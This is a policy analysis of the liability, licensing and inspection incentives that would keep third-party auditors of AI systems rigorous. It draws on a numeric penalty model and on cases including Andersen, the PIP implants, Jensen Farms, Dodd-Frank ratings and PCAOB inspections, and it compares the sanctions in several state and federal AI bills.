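An auditor that certifies a dangerous AI system can lose future clients, lose its license, be fined, and have to pay damages to the people the system injures. Clients may leave even if the law imposes no penalty. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Hundreds of clients then left Andersen, and it stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's conviction for obstructing justice in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

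Andersen's clients left because investors no longer trusted accounts with its signature on them. A developer that wants a certificate only for legal protection has no such reason to leave a disgraced auditor, as long as courts still honor the auditor's certificates. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* expects every licensed verifier to have a track record. That record will matter to developers whose customers read it. For other developers' auditors, the deterrent against certifying harmful systems has to come from the law.

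### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier model of legal value, a rigorous auditor earns 0.6(5 + r) − 2 per applicant and a lax one earns r, where r is the legal value of a certificate. If r is 10, the lax auditor earns 10 per applicant, 3 more than the rigorous auditor's 7.

Suppose the law now makes an auditor pay a penalty P whenever a bad system it certified causes harm and someone traces the harm to the system. The lax auditor certifies everyone, including the 40 percent of applicants whose systems are bad. If each bad system has a 10 percent chance of causing a traced harm, the lax auditor expects to pay 0.4 × 0.1 × P, or 0.04P, per applicant. The rigorous auditor certifies no bad systems and pays nothing. Rigor is more profitable only if 0.04P exceeds 3, the lax auditor's extra profit per applicant before penalties, so P must exceed 75. If each unit is $1 million, the penalty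 must be more than $75 million for an audit that costs $2 million.

The figure grows quickly when harms are rare or hard to trace.

| Chance that a bad system causes serious harm | Chance that someone traces the harm | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 75 |
| 20% | 10% | 375 |
| 2% | 50% | 750 |
| 2% | 10% | 3,750 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 37,500 |

Delay has a similar effect. If the auditor pays ten years after it issues the certificate, and discounts future payments at 5 percent a year, the penalty in the first row has to rise from 75 to about 122. A more generous safe harbor also requires a larger penalty. A penalty of 25 is enough when the legal value is 5, but it has to exceed 175 when the legal value is 20.

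A penalty of 75 makes rigor profitable as a general policy, but it doesn't stop a rigorous auditor from passing one client whose system it knows is bad. The auditor would collect 15 for that certificate and expect to lose only 7.5. The penalty has to exceed 150 to prevent this.

Too large a penalty leads auditors to refuse good systems, because they are never certain that a system is good. If the penalty were 750 and the chance of a traced harm were still 10 percent, the auditor would refuse any system with more than a 20 percent chance of being bad, even though most systems near that threshold would be good.

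Losing a license can be a large enough penalty even if the auditor pays no cash. A rigorous auditor with 20 applicants a year earns 140 a year, so within a year of losing its license it would lose more than the 75 needed. If it were lax, it would certify eight bad systems a year and could expect a traced harm about every 15 months. But the threat is too weak for rare disasters. When the chance of a traced harm is one in a thousand, the penalty has to exceed 7,500, more than the auditor would earn in fifty years. The threat also means little to an auditor that plans to leave the business soon.

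### The PIP breast implants

Some 300,000 women around the world received breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company. European law required an outside assessor, and in 1997 PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV Rheinland had to approve PIP's quality system, examine the implants' design documents, and visit periodically to check that PIP kept to the approved system. The design documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone.

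TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. During that time it never examined PIP's business records or had an implant tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that his staff hid the evidence before the visits. TÜV Rheinland might have exposed the fraud by comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. French health inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

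PIP went into liquidation that month, and a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison in 2013. PIP's liability insurance was small and covered only injuries in France, so thousands of women sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland replied that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, demanded €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what duties the company had under European law. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that an assessor's work is meant to protect patients, but that the assessor has no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or examine business records. The assessor must, however, take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Under the ruling, national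 law governs when a patient can claim damages from an assessor that negligently fails in its duties.

The German court rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because the lower courts had found no such warning signs. In February 2020, in a case brought by a public health insurer that had paid to replace implants, it held that German law allows damages claims against a negligent assessor. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

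French courts also disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court revived the case in 2018. The Paris Court of Appeal found in May 2021 that the company had been negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered it to make €60 million in provisional payments, €3,000 to each of 20,000 women. Experts still had to assess individual injuries after the 2021 ruling, more than a decade after PIP closed.

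Such a distant and uncertain penalty gives an auditor much less reason to work carefully than its size suggests. The German outcome in Schmitt's case also shows that liability for negligence depends on what the auditor was required to do. If an AI law required an auditor only to review a developer's testing policy, the auditor could do that well, never ask for the dusk tests, and owe the pedestrian's family nothing. The EU has since begun requiring medical device assessors to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

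### The cantaloupes at Jensen Farms

In late July 2011 a private auditor inspected the packing house at Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, and gave it 96 points out of 100, a "superior" rating. People began falling ill within days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 147 illnesses and 33 deaths from listeria bacteria on the farm's melons.

FDA inspectors later found pools of water on the packing house floor and equipment that was hard to clean. The farm had also stopped using disinfectant in the water that washed the melons. The auditor had mentioned this in his report but took off no points for it. The audit followed a checklist from the auditing company, Primus Labs, which did not require growers to follow the FDA's non-binding advice.

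Unlike PIP, Jensen Farms doesn't seem to have hidden anything that mattered. The auditor visited the right building and wrote down an important fact, so a duty to look harder would not have solved the problem. He needed a standard that treated unsafe washing as a reason to fail the farm. Liability could have given Primus Labs a reason to write one, but only if the company expected courts to hold it responsible for a weak checklist.

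Jensen Farms filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and the two brothers who owned it pleaded guilty to federal misdemeanors and received probation. Victims sued the distributor, retailers and Primus Labs. Courts disagreed about whether an auditor owes any duty to people who eat a client's food, and settlements ended much of the litigation before an appeals court could clearly resolve the question. The brothers also sued Primus Labs, blaming its audit for part of their losses.

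Primus Labs had passed the inspection to a subcontractor, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill that would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed IVOs, would let an IVO give part of an assessment to a specialist but hold the IVO fully responsible for the whole.

### When liability makes auditors too cautious

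The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which removed credit ratings from many federal rules, also made rating agencies easier to sue. An investor could bring a fraud claim by alleging facts that strongly suggested an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. The act also repealed an exemption that had protected agencies from liability as experts for ratings in the official documents for a bond sale.

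The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers use their ratings in those documents. SEC rules required the documents for some asset-backed securities to include ratings, so new public sales of these securities stalled. Within days the SEC said it would not enforce the requirement, and later extended this relief indefinitely. Part of the new liability therefore never took effect in practice. A safe harbor for AI would be vulnerable to the same tactic if only a few auditors could issue certificates and all of them stopped work when the law made them liable.

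*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act and found no evidence that they became more accurate. After the act, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning speculative-grade ratings for bonds that did not default within a year. Bond prices also moved less when an agency downgraded a bond, which suggests that investors learned less from downgrades.

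They attribute this to agencies protecting their reputations. An agency that fears looking soft gives a low rating even when its own analysis supports a higher one. In line with this, the changes were larger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P therefore had more future business to protect.

The result has limits. Many speculative-grade bonds never default, so even a fair speculative-grade rating will often count as a false warning. Few companies defaulted as the economy recovered, which raises the number of false warnings, although the researchers tried to control for the business cycle. Dodd-Frank also increased both the agencies' liability and their regulation. Still, the study is good evidence that a larger penalty can change an auditor's reports without making the auditor better informed.

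AI auditors could respond in the same way, by refusing to audit unfamiliar systems or by filling their reports with so many warnings that a court could not tell which were serious. They would be most likely to do this if they had to pay for every harm, however carefully they had worked. If they had to pay only for harm caused by careless work, they could protect themselves by auditing properly, provided a court could tell careful work from careless work.

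### Inspecting the auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors examine the records of selected audits, so they can criticize a careless audit even if the client's accounts turn out to be correct.

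This greatly reduces the penalty the model requires. If inspectors examine one in ten of the lax auditor's cases and always notice that it did no work, a penalty above 30 is enough to make rigor the better choice for the auditor, however rare or hard to trace the harms are. Back-checks also find poor audits before anyone is hurt, but they require a second test of the client's system, while inspecting records requires only access to the auditor's files.

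DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the PCAOB, which inspects auditors. The firms that left tended to be lower in quality than those that stayed, and their former clients' new auditors were more likely to warn that a company might not survive. Other parts of the law raised the cost of auditing, so inspection was probably only one of the reasons these firms left.

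Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when the auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' internal controls and gave more warnings that a client might fail. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits.

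Investors responded less to rating downgrades after Dodd-Frank, which shows that more warnings are not always better. By contrast, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that investors responded more strongly to a company's unexpected earnings after its auditor came under the inspection program, apparently because they trusted the figures more.

Lennox and Pittman (2010) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that companies didn't seem to use the PCAOB's inspection reports to judge the quality of audit firms. One likely reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

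Inspections worried the large firms enough that some of their staff cheated. Staff at KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, and some of them improved the records of those audits beforehand. KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty in 2019 for this and for cheating on internal training exams. A supervisor of AI auditors would have to keep secret which audits it will inspect and require auditors to seal their records when they finish an audit.

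Together, these studies support inspection more strongly than the ratings study supports liability. However, PCAOB inspectors could compare a financial audit with detailed professional standards, which AI auditing lacks. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and had no comprehensive standards for audit procedures. Until such standards exist, inspectors can check whether an AI auditor did the work it promised, but will find it harder to judge whether that work was sufficient.

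### Sanctions in the AI laws and bills

The AI laws and bills rely mainly on the threat of withdrawing an auditor's license or registration. They differ most in whether harm from a certified system is a reason for withdrawal.

| Law or bill | What harm from a certified system does to the auditor's approval |
|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | The Attorney General may revoke it after a "significant harm" |
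| SB 813, June 2026 | Not a listed ground |
| SB 813, enacted | Not a listed ground |
| AB 1405, California's registry law | Not a ground unless the auditor also broke the act's rules |
| Connecticut, section 33 | The state may revoke it if the harm shows a material deficiency in the auditor's methods |
| Ohio, HB 628 | The Attorney General must revoke it after a material harm of the type the auditor verifies against, but may first allow a cure |

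The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is the strictest of these proposals, making revocation mandatory even if the auditor was not careless. In the model, an auditor that has 20 applicants a year and misses only one bad system in ten could expect to lose its license over a traced harm about once every twelve years, compared with every 15 months for the lax auditor. The rule clearly favors rigor, but it also penalizes larger auditors. A careful auditor with 200 applicants a year would lose its license almost as often as a lax one with 20.

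Ohio's Attorney General can soften the rule by giving an auditor a chance to fix the problem when the public interest requires it. That would help a careful auditor that had made one mistake, but it could also help a careless one that had verified so many systems that the state was afraid to close it. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when they agreed to defer prosecuting KPMG over illegal tax shelters. A conviction could have destroyed the firm and left only three large accounting firms.

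The Connecticut General Assembly tied revocation to the quality of the auditor's work. Under section 33, the state can revoke approval if a verified model causes the type of harm the program was meant to prevent and that harm also reflects "a material deficiency" in the program's methods, standards or processes. This rule is fairer to a careful auditor than revocation for harm alone, but the state needs enough expertise to judge whether the harm resulted from a flawed method or from chance. The state can also revoke approval before any harm occurs if it finds the verification process ineffective or misleading.

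Section 33 contains no fines for verification bodies, and the license they could lose may not be worth much. The pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030, so a body that loses its license gives up at most three years of business unless the state extends the program. The replacement provisions in the later act may differ in detail.

California moved in the opposite direction from Ohio. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the March 2025 version of SB 813 gave auditors a three-year designation, which the Attorney General could revoke after a certified system caused a significant harm. By June 2026, the listed grounds for revocation concerned only the auditor's own conduct, such as conflicts of interest, poor records and material misrepresentations. The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, adds cybersecurity lapses but still doesn't mention harm. The agency could treat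 a harm as a sign of incompetence, which is a listed ground, but it would have to establish that connection itself.

Losing IVO status would also do little harm to a California auditor, since its clients could still mention later audits in court. Removal from the registry under AB 1405 would be more serious, because from 2029 a removed auditor can no longer sell covered audits in the state. According to CalMatters, the agency can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, but before removing an auditor it must give notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix or contest the problem. Complaints about accountants go to the state's accountancy board instead.

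AB 1405 sets no fine of its own, but it makes a careless audit easier to expose. An auditor must describe gaps in its evidence and anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess. It must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years, and it may not retaliate against employees who report violations. The public can report misconduct through the agency's website. In the pedestrian case, if the dusk tests fell within the audit's scope and the auditor knew they were missing, it would have to state that it had not seen them.

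California also prohibits an IVO from accepting a fee that depends on the result of its assessment. In the model, developers pay only if they pass, but charging them in advance would leave the auditors' earnings unchanged. A developer that doesn't know whether it will pass should be willing to pay a rigorous auditor up to 9 in advance for a 60 percent chance of a certificate worth 15. It would pay a lax auditor 10 for a certain certificate worth 10. After the cost of the audit, the rigorous auditor earns 7 and the lax one earns 10. The prohibition removes the crudest form of pressure on a particular audit, but lax auditing remains more profitable.

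The FRONTIER Act would instead make an individual answerable by requiring the IVO's lead partner to sign a statement that the report is accurate and omits no material information. The IVO would send the report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the government would have the original findings even if the developer objected to them. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is generally a crime. The threat of prosecution could deter a partner from lying, but it would not apply to one who honestly believed the results of a poor test.

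Fathom, which supports the bill, says the bill would let the government revoke a verifier's license when its work "does not hold up in the field". The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for developers that break the bill's reporting rules. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would pass $75 million in less than three months, so a similar penalty for verifiers could be large enough to matter in the model.

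### Who is left to sue

A license sanction may deter future careless audits, but it doesn't compensate the person already injured. Under Ohio's bill, it might not help that person in court either. The developer gains a presumption against liability if a licensed body had verified the system at the time of the injury, and it still meets that condition if the state later revokes the body's license.

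The pedestrian's family could overcome Ohio's presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct by the defendant, such as recklessness or a misleading omission to the verification body. The family would also have to show that this misconduct was a proximate cause of the death. An auditor's carelessness doesn't count as misconduct by the developer. If the developer had disclosed everything, including the dusk tests, it could have kept its protection even if the auditor ignored them.

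The family might then sue the fleet company or the auditor. But Ohio's presumption applies to any "civil action" over injury from a verified system, not only to suits against developers. As worded, it could also protect the fleet company, and the auditor might argue that its own verification protects it too. California's March 2025 draft had the same flaw. A legislature could avoid this by barring auditors from relying on certificates they issued.

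Without such a barrier, American law gives the family a plausible but uncertain claim against the auditor. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes she had bought relying on the magazine's seal of approval. The pedestrian had never heard of the application's certificate, so the family would need a different argument. Courts sometimes hold a company liable if it takes on work meant to protect other people and does it carelessly, and the family would argue that checking a self-driving system is such work.

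Financial auditors have stronger protection. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor is generally not liable for ordinary negligence to investors who are not its clients, in part because a single mistake could expose the auditor to liability far out of proportion to its fault. That case was about lost money, and courts are usually more willing to allow claims for physical injury. A business that lost its savings to a certified email agent might therefore have a weaker claim against the auditor than the pedestrian's family would.

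The developer is one of the parties most likely to sue the auditor, and a safe harbor that protects it from liability gives it less reason to do so. The Jensen brothers had a reason to sue Primus Labs because the outbreak ruined them. A developer that owes its victims nothing has much less to recover from a careless auditor, and may want to hire that auditor again.

If neither the developer nor the auditor is liable, the injured person bears the loss and neither company has a financial reason to prevent the next one, a result Brundage and colleagues warned against. If only the auditor is liable, with damages of 750 for each traced harm, the rigorous auditor that misses one bad system in ten would expect to pay 3 per applicant, more than the 2 it spends on the audit. It would have to raise its fees or turn away risky systems. Letting victims claim from both companies, and dividing the damages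 according to fault, would keep both careful.

### Whether a small auditor could pay

TÜV Rheinland had annual revenue of almost €2 billion when the Toulon court ordered it to pay €60 million. Many AI auditors are nonprofits or young companies that could not pay even a small part of that. An auditor with assets of 30 can lose only 30, even if the penalty is 75. The lax auditor then expects to lose only 1.2 per applicant and keeps most of the 3 it gains from laxity. Fines and damages therefore have the least effect on the auditors with the fewest assets, as they do on poor developers.

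California's trade groups wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, but the state doesn't require auditors to hold minimum capital or carry insurance. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have particular experience or a record of similar audits. An auditor with no record may also have few assets and little future business to lose.

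The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability. Insurance would give victims money to claim, but insured auditors, like insured developers, could become less careful unless the insurer inspects their work or makes them bear part of each loss. Insurers that are excluding AI damage from ordinary corporate policies may also not want to insure AI auditors until they can judge which ones are competent.

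A supervisor could also build up the penalty from the auditor's own fees. Suppose it holds back a fifth of every fee for five years and returns the money if no serious defect comes to light. A lax auditor with 20 clients a year, each paying 10, would have 200 at stake after five years. If a single traced harm costs the auditor the whole fund, that is enough for the first row of the table. It is also enough for the second row, which requires 375, if losing its license would cost the auditor at least another 175. A catastrophe with a 0.2 percent chance of happening would require 37,500, far more than the fund holds. For those risks, a supervisor would have to inspect the audits before anything goes wrong.
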